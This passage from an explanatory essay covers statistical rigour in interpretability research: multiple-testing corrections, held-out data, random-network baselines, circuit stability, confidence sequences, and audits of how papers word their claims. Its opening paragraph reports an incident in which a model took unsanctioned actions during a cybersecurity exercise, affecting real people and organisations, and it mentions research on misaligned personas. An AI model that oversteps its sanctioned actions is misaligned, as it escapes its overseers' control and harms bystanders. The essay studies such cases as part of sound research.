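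The distinction matters in practice because companies now use such evidence to explain real incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) investigates a security exercise in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) says that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Averages from a hundred honeypots can't establish that for a single run. A more direct test would replay the transcript up to the decision many times, with and without the proposed feature, and compare how often the model takes the same action.

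## Statistical error and what a report should state

A search through thousands of features will turn up some that look important by chance. Suppose a dictionary contains 16,000 features unrelated to grammatical number and 20 that respond to it. A researcher compares each feature on singular and plural openings and keeps those with a p-value below 0.01. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if only chance is at work, so about 160 of the unrelated features will pass. If the test also detects 16 of the 20 features that respond to number, about nine in ten of the features kept are false positives.

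### Many tests and reused data

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 16,000 features, 0.01 becomes about 0.0000006, and the chance of any false hit is at most 1%. This strict threshold misses weak but real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false hits among all hits. To keep that share at 10%, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k where the p-value is at most 0.1 × k/16,000, and keeps the first k features. If 16 features pass, the sixteenth must have a p-value of at most 0.0001.

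Neither correction removes a confounder such as the feature for words ending in "s". With 1,000 openings in each group, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations passes even the Bonferroni threshold, and a spelling feature would easily produce a larger difference.

Choosing features and measuring them on the same data also exaggerates their effects. Suppose 1,000 features are each ablated on 50 openings, and no ablation changes m on average, but the change varies between openings with a standard deviation of 1.0. Each feature's average change then has a standard error of 0.14. Ablating the ten features with the largest averages will seem to raise m by nearly 0.4, but on 50 new openings the average change for the same ten will be about zero. The study of misaligned personas in GPT-4o is open to this bias because it selected, tuned and measured its ten features on the same 44 questions.

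The solution is to divide the data into three sets before starting. The researcher ranks and labels features on the first set, and chooses the layer, the number of features and any steering strength on the second. The third set gives the final score and should be used only once, because a researcher who sees the score, changes the features and tests again is using that set for selection. In the agreement example, the data should be divided by noun, so that all examples with the same noun are in the same set. If "The teachers" is in the first set and "These teachers" is in the third, the final score partly measures how well the features handle a word that helped to select them.

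### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, without correction for multiple tests, found places in the fish's brain that seemed to predict emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on BERT, a language model, with random weights. The experiment used 300 sentences from film reviews to find the main directions of variation in each layer, then tested whether each direction correlated with the text's sentiment. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05, although the network had learned nothing.

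A correction for multiple tests should remove those hits, but a second experiment shows a problem that it would not fix. Linear probes trained on the activations of the real BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing at every layer. Yet when the experiment trained the same probes on 100 random copies of BERT, no layer of the real model did significantly better than the copies. The p-value for this comparison is

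p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies).

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 copies it is 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Words like "awful" also affect the activations of a random network, and a probe may need nothing more to predict sentiment, so this result does not show that BERT has no representation of sentiment. The comparison measures what training added, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The model's word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance, and this fell to about 38% after the vectors passed through layers with random weights. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, though by the end of the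 network the difference was too large to be due to chance. Most of the location information that the probes found was therefore already in the word vectors.

Shuffling the labels "singular" and "plural" and repeating the whole search shows how good a result selection alone can produce. This takes little compute because the researcher can reuse the stored activations. *The Dead Salmons* argues that such checks generally need little compute, and many do. But for a claim about sparse-autoencoder features, a full comparison with random networks would require training a new autoencoder on every random copy.

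More data reduces sampling error, but it cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same results. In the earlier model m = 4 · max(a, b) − 2, if the only test is to ablate everything outside the proposed circuit, even a million openings will not show whether the right circuit is {a}, {b} or {a, b}. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves, for an equivalent network, that a different kind of intervention can settle the question. Setting a to 1 after a singular noun raises m to 2 in the full model, but the circuit {b} predicts no change, so {b} is ruled out. Setting b to 1 rules out {a} in the same way, leaving only {a, b}.

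### How much circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much a circuit changes when researchers repeat the search on slightly different data. They used the bootstrap, which creates new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original one, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. They made 100 such datasets for each task, repeated the entire search on each, and used the Jaccard index to compare the resulting circuits. This index is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 60 have an index of 60/140, or 0.43.

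Méloux and colleagues studied circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, on tasks that included subject–verb agreement. They found that the circuits were highly unstable under nearly every kind of change they tried, including new data, reworded prompts and different corruptions. (They did not reword the agreement prompts, which were too simple.) They also varied several settings of the method at once in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must complete a date with a later year. This produced many different circuits, and no method was consistently more stable than the others.

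They trace the instability to three stages. The exact effect of a component varies a great deal between inputs from the same task, the gradient shortcuts add error, and the cut-off for including a connection turns small differences into large ones. The cut-off can make circuits differ substantially even when the researcher has measured every effect quite accurately. Suppose every search finds the same 50 strong connections, and another 100 have effects so close to the cut-off that each has an even chance of being included. Two searches will then typically return 100 connections each and share 75 of them, for an index of 75/125, or 0.6.

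A low index therefore doesn't always undermine the explanation. In this example, the 50 strong connections are stable, so a claim about them would still hold. Reporting how often each feature or connection appears across the 100 searches is more informative than reporting a single average. The bootstrap measures only the uncertainty of an average effect, so the report should state the spread between openings separately.

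### Formal tests of a whole circuit

In 2024, *Hypothesis testing the circuit hypothesis in LLMs* turned three requirements for an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the inputs.
- Independence: after the removal of the circuit, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the scores of the full model.
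- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researcher has added to it. A Bonferroni correction accounts for the number of connections tested.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built into models by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
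| Completing the documentation of a function | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Completing "Mary gave the apple to" | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a date with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The four circuits researchers had found in trained models were still far better than random ones. For two of them, removing a fifth of the connections made little difference.

In these tests, passing means that the data show no significant departure from the ideal, so a small dataset makes it easier to pass. If a circuit outscores the model on 60% of inputs, 20 inputs will probably not reveal the imbalance, but 1,000 will. The Bonferroni correction also makes passing easier, because it makes each unnecessary connection harder to detect. The equivalence test measures only how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every input fails, whereas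 one that scores 3 above it on half of the inputs and 3 below it on the others passes. An interval for the size of the difference avoids both problems, because it is wide when there is little data and shows whether the difference is large enough to matter.

### Intervals for an experiment that somebody is watching

For any score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that contains the true average with probability of at least 1 − δ:

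average ± √(log(2/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of inputs. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. The interval is then ±0.10 with 200 inputs, and it takes 738 inputs to reach ±0.05.

This holds only if the researcher fixes n in advance. In practice, people watch the score as the experiment runs and stop when it looks convincing, and each look makes it more likely that they stop on a score that looks convincing only by chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence provides an interval for every possible n, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true value, so the researcher can stop at any time. The simplest version divides δ among the sample sizes, giving 6δ/(π²n²) to size n, which adds up to δ over all n. At 200 inputs, this widens the interval from ±0.10 to ±0.19.

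A second version gives a much narrower interval when the scores vary little. For each possible value of the average, it simulates a gambler who bets against that value at fair odds. If the value is right, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The method discards every value against which the gambler reaches that multiple, and the remaining values form the interval.

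Asiaee tried both versions on circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads for the prompts about Mary and John, copying the heads' values from the run on the original prompt into a run on a corrupted one. After 2,000 prompts, the simple interval was about ±0.070 and the betting interval about ±0.005. The simple interval required 1,875 prompts to establish that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the behaviour, and the betting interval required 102.

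The scores are precise, but they differ little between circuits. Circuits of three, seven and thirteen heads recovered 96.4%, 95.9% and 97.2% of the behaviour, respectively. One reason for caution is that Asiaee cut off every result at 0% and 100% before averaging, because the method needs a score with fixed limits. A prompt on which the circuit overshoots to 130% therefore counts as 100%, although Miller and colleagues showed that such overshooting can be a sign of an unfaithful circuit.

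The interval is also valid only for the interventions that the researcher chose. In an image classifier, Asiaee compared the original network with a version that kept half of the units in one layer. Both networks received the same swaps, in which some units took their values from another image. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A report that gives only one of these figures needs to explain why it used that swap probability.

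The same formulas show how separate test data reduces the number of openings needed. To get intervals of ±0.05 that hold for all 16,000 features at once, the researcher has to replace δ with δ/16,000, which raises the requirement from 738 openings to about 2,700 for every feature. Testing one set of features, chosen beforehand on other data, takes 738 openings in total.

### How published papers do at present

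Two teams have examined how well interpretability papers support their claims.

| | Lin and Liu, first audit | Lin and Liu, second audit | Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 10 papers, picked by hand | 30 papers | 186 claims in 50 papers |
| Material | Main text | Title, abstract and publication details | Full text |
| Coders | One person | Two people | A language model with human oversight, then seven models |
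| Main finding | No paper has a section on identification assumptions | The same | 53.5% of claims can be read as stronger than their evidence |

The identification assumptions are those described earlier, such as the absence of dormant routes. In their first audit, Lin and Liu found that six of the ten papers discussed such assumptions in part and four did not state them. By their criteria, none of the papers contained a test that could falsify its claim, though three checked how sensitive their results were. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim required.

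The second audit adds less than its size suggests. Its coders read only abstracts, so they could hardly have found a section on assumptions, which would be in the body of a paper. Their agreement was also weak on some questions. They agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions for 57% of the papers, when chance would have produced about 42%. That is a kappa of 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.43 and 0.56 for the other questions. The number of papers that substitute a score for an argument is 19 or 26 out of 30, depending on how one resolves the disagreements.

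Lin and Liu argue that the weak agreement supports their case because it shows that papers do not state their assumptions clearly, but it could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear. The first audit's finding that none of the ten papers had such a section is more solid. Even if those papers had been a random sample, though, up to a quarter of all papers could still have one. And since the field has never had a convention of writing these sections, their absence is weak evidence that the authors had not thought about their assumptions.

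Joshi and colleagues studied how papers word their claims. They had Claude Opus 4.5 extract each claim and rate its method and its language on the causal ladder. A claim had a gap if its language was on a higher rung than its method. Most gaps were of one rung, such as a patching result described as "the circuit". Many of the larger gaps were probing results described with words like "encodes". The rate of gaps was 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so the brevity of abstracts does not explain them.

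The 53.5% figure depends heavily on the procedure. Excusing claims whose only fault is a phrase like "the circuit" or a conventional verb lowers it to 47%. When seven models rated the same claims with a fixed prompt, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. Opus 4.5's rate with this prompt was 42%, nearly 12 percentage points lower than in the original session. All seven models agreed on the strength of the language for only 34% of claims, and their overall agreement on it fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. People checked 43 claims against the original papers and found 84% free of errors. Most of the errors concerned where in the paper a claim appeared.

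The coding rules also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues describe their aim as measuring how a hurried reader might misunderstand a paper, and the rule is defensible for that purpose. They warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy, and one of their examples of inflated language comes from a paper whose results several groups have replicated.

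The audits give good reason to think that many papers leave readers to work out what the evidence supports, but we can't use them to estimate how many published explanations are wrong. That would require repeating the experiments from a random sample of papers on new data.

### Proposals for better reports

Lin and Liu want conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists:

1. The abstract states whether the claim is causal or about association.
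2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how the conclusion changes without it, or state what finding would count against it.
5. The authors discuss what remains of the conclusion if the main assumptions fail.

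The one-page checklist by Joshi and colleagues applies to every claim, causal or not. Authors use it to state the exact quantity they measured and the rungs of their method and claim. If the claim is on a higher rung than the method, they must either run a stronger experiment or weaken the wording. They also list the alternatives that the evidence does not exclude, the settings they varied, and the models, tasks and languages to which the result applies.

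In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) focus more on what happens after publication. They begin with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of how small networks learn certain mathematical operations. A third study later found that both were partly right but not comparable, because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed attempts and small corrections that do not fit in a paper, and gradually turn the lessons into guidelines. The platform would also link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it, and warn people following the claim if an assumption turned out to be false.

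They give a ten-step audit for activation patching as an example. The auditor collects the code, prompts and random seeds, checks that the corrupted prompts are realistic, reproduces part of the results, and then varies the metric, the corruption and the data. In their invented medical case, a model labels patient descriptions as urgent or not, and the only problem is that the metric was the probability of "urgent" alone. Suppose a patch raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.3, but also raises the probability of "not urgent" from 0.2 to 0.3, while the total probability of other words falls by 0.2. The metric shows a large effect, but the model's preference between the two answers has not changed.

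The first two proposals rely on authors to describe their own work honestly, and neither would necessarily have caught this mistake. An audit could have, but somebody has to do it, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their platform has not yet attracted the users it needs. Authors can avoid Lin and Liu's rules by removing the causal language, which makes the paper more accurate but leaves readers without the assumptions. Joshi and colleagues' checklist solves that problem with less effort, though authors can easily fill its line for "alternatives not ruled out" with a token example. The checklist is the best starting point for most papers, but claims that somebody plans to act on should come with a full list of assumptions.

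None of the three lists includes how many features, layers and settings the researcher tried before arriving at the result. A reader needs this number to judge how much of the result could be due to selection, and recording it takes almost no effort.

#### The cost to exploratory work

Strict rules could discourage open-ended exploration, which is how researchers first found many features. A researcher browsing a dictionary has no hypothesis to register, and setting aside test data leaves less to explore. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. Joshi and colleagues say that their checklist should not raise barriers to publication, and that a narrow claim with clear limits contributes more than a broad one with weak support. Lan and colleagues want minimal guidelines that researchers can revise, and warn against treating a completed checklist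 as proof of quality.

A recognisably exploratory paper can reasonably omit confidence intervals and a list of assumptions when reporting a result such as "We looked at 500 features and found one that seems to track grammatical number". If the same feature is presented in the abstract as part of the model's mechanism for agreement, it needs a test on new data.

### A model report

The table below is a report on the earlier agreement claim, whose thresholds were set before anyone saw the results. All the results are invented.

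| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In Pythia-70M, two features at the noun after layer 3, "plural noun" and "singular noun", preserve at least 70% of the effect of grammatical number on m. Swapping their values within a pair of openings reverses the sign of m in at least 80% of pairs. We do not claim that no other features would do as well. |
| Inputs | 200 pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", 160 with regular and 40 with irregular plurals. Every noun is a single token, and none appears in the selection data. |
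| Selection data | 2,000 openings to rank 32,768 features and label the top ten; 100 further pairs to choose among the 45 possible pairs of features. We tried layers 2 and 3. |
| Intervention | For the first result, we replace the error term and all other features with their averages over the 400 test openings. For the second, we swap the two features and leave everything else, including the error term, unchanged. |
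| Metric | m = log P("are") − log P("is"). The first result is the share of the difference in mean m between plural and singular openings that remains. The second is the share of pairs in which both signs reverse. |
| Results | 76% of the difference remains (regular nouns 81%, irregular 56%). The signs reverse in 172 of 200 pairs, or 86% (regular 150 of 160, irregular 22 of 40). |
| Curve | 1 feature: 41%. 2 features: 76%. 10 features: 88%. 100 features: 94%. All features without the error term: 96%. |
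| Baselines | Best of 100 random pairs of features: 6%. Best pair from a dictionary of random directions after the same search: 37%. A single direction, the difference between the plural and singular averages: 82%. |
| Intervals | 95% intervals: 72–80% for the difference that remains, from resampling whole pairs, and 81–90% for the reversals. We fixed the number of pairs in advance. In 100 repeated searches on resampled selection data, 83 returned the same two features. |
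| Assumptions | (1) Number reaches the later layers only through the noun's position. This holds because the noun is the last token. (2) The swap does not open an unused route. Keeping later neurons within their normal ranges undid 5 of the 172 reversals; we did not test for unusual combinations. (3) The result does not depend on one dictionary. The best pair from a second dictionary preserved 71%. |
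| Failed tests | The swap worked on only 55% of irregular pairs. With replacement values from randomly chosen openings instead of averages, 66% of the difference remained, which is below our threshold. In layer 2, the best pair preserved 52% on the selection data. |

An abstract could truthfully say that both results passed their thresholds, but the failed tests listed in the report limit what the researcher can conclude. The features work much less well on nouns like "children", so either the label "plural noun" is too broad or other features encode whether irregular nouns are singular or plural. In addition, the first result passed its threshold with only one of the two replacement values.

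One baseline, a single direction computed from labelled examples, preserved slightly more of the behaviour than the two features did, so the autoencoder has not produced a smaller explanation here. For regular nouns in two-word openings, the evidence supports the conclusion that swapping the two features usually reverses Pythia-70M's preference between "is" and "are", and that these features are one of several ways to capture most of the information that the later layers use.
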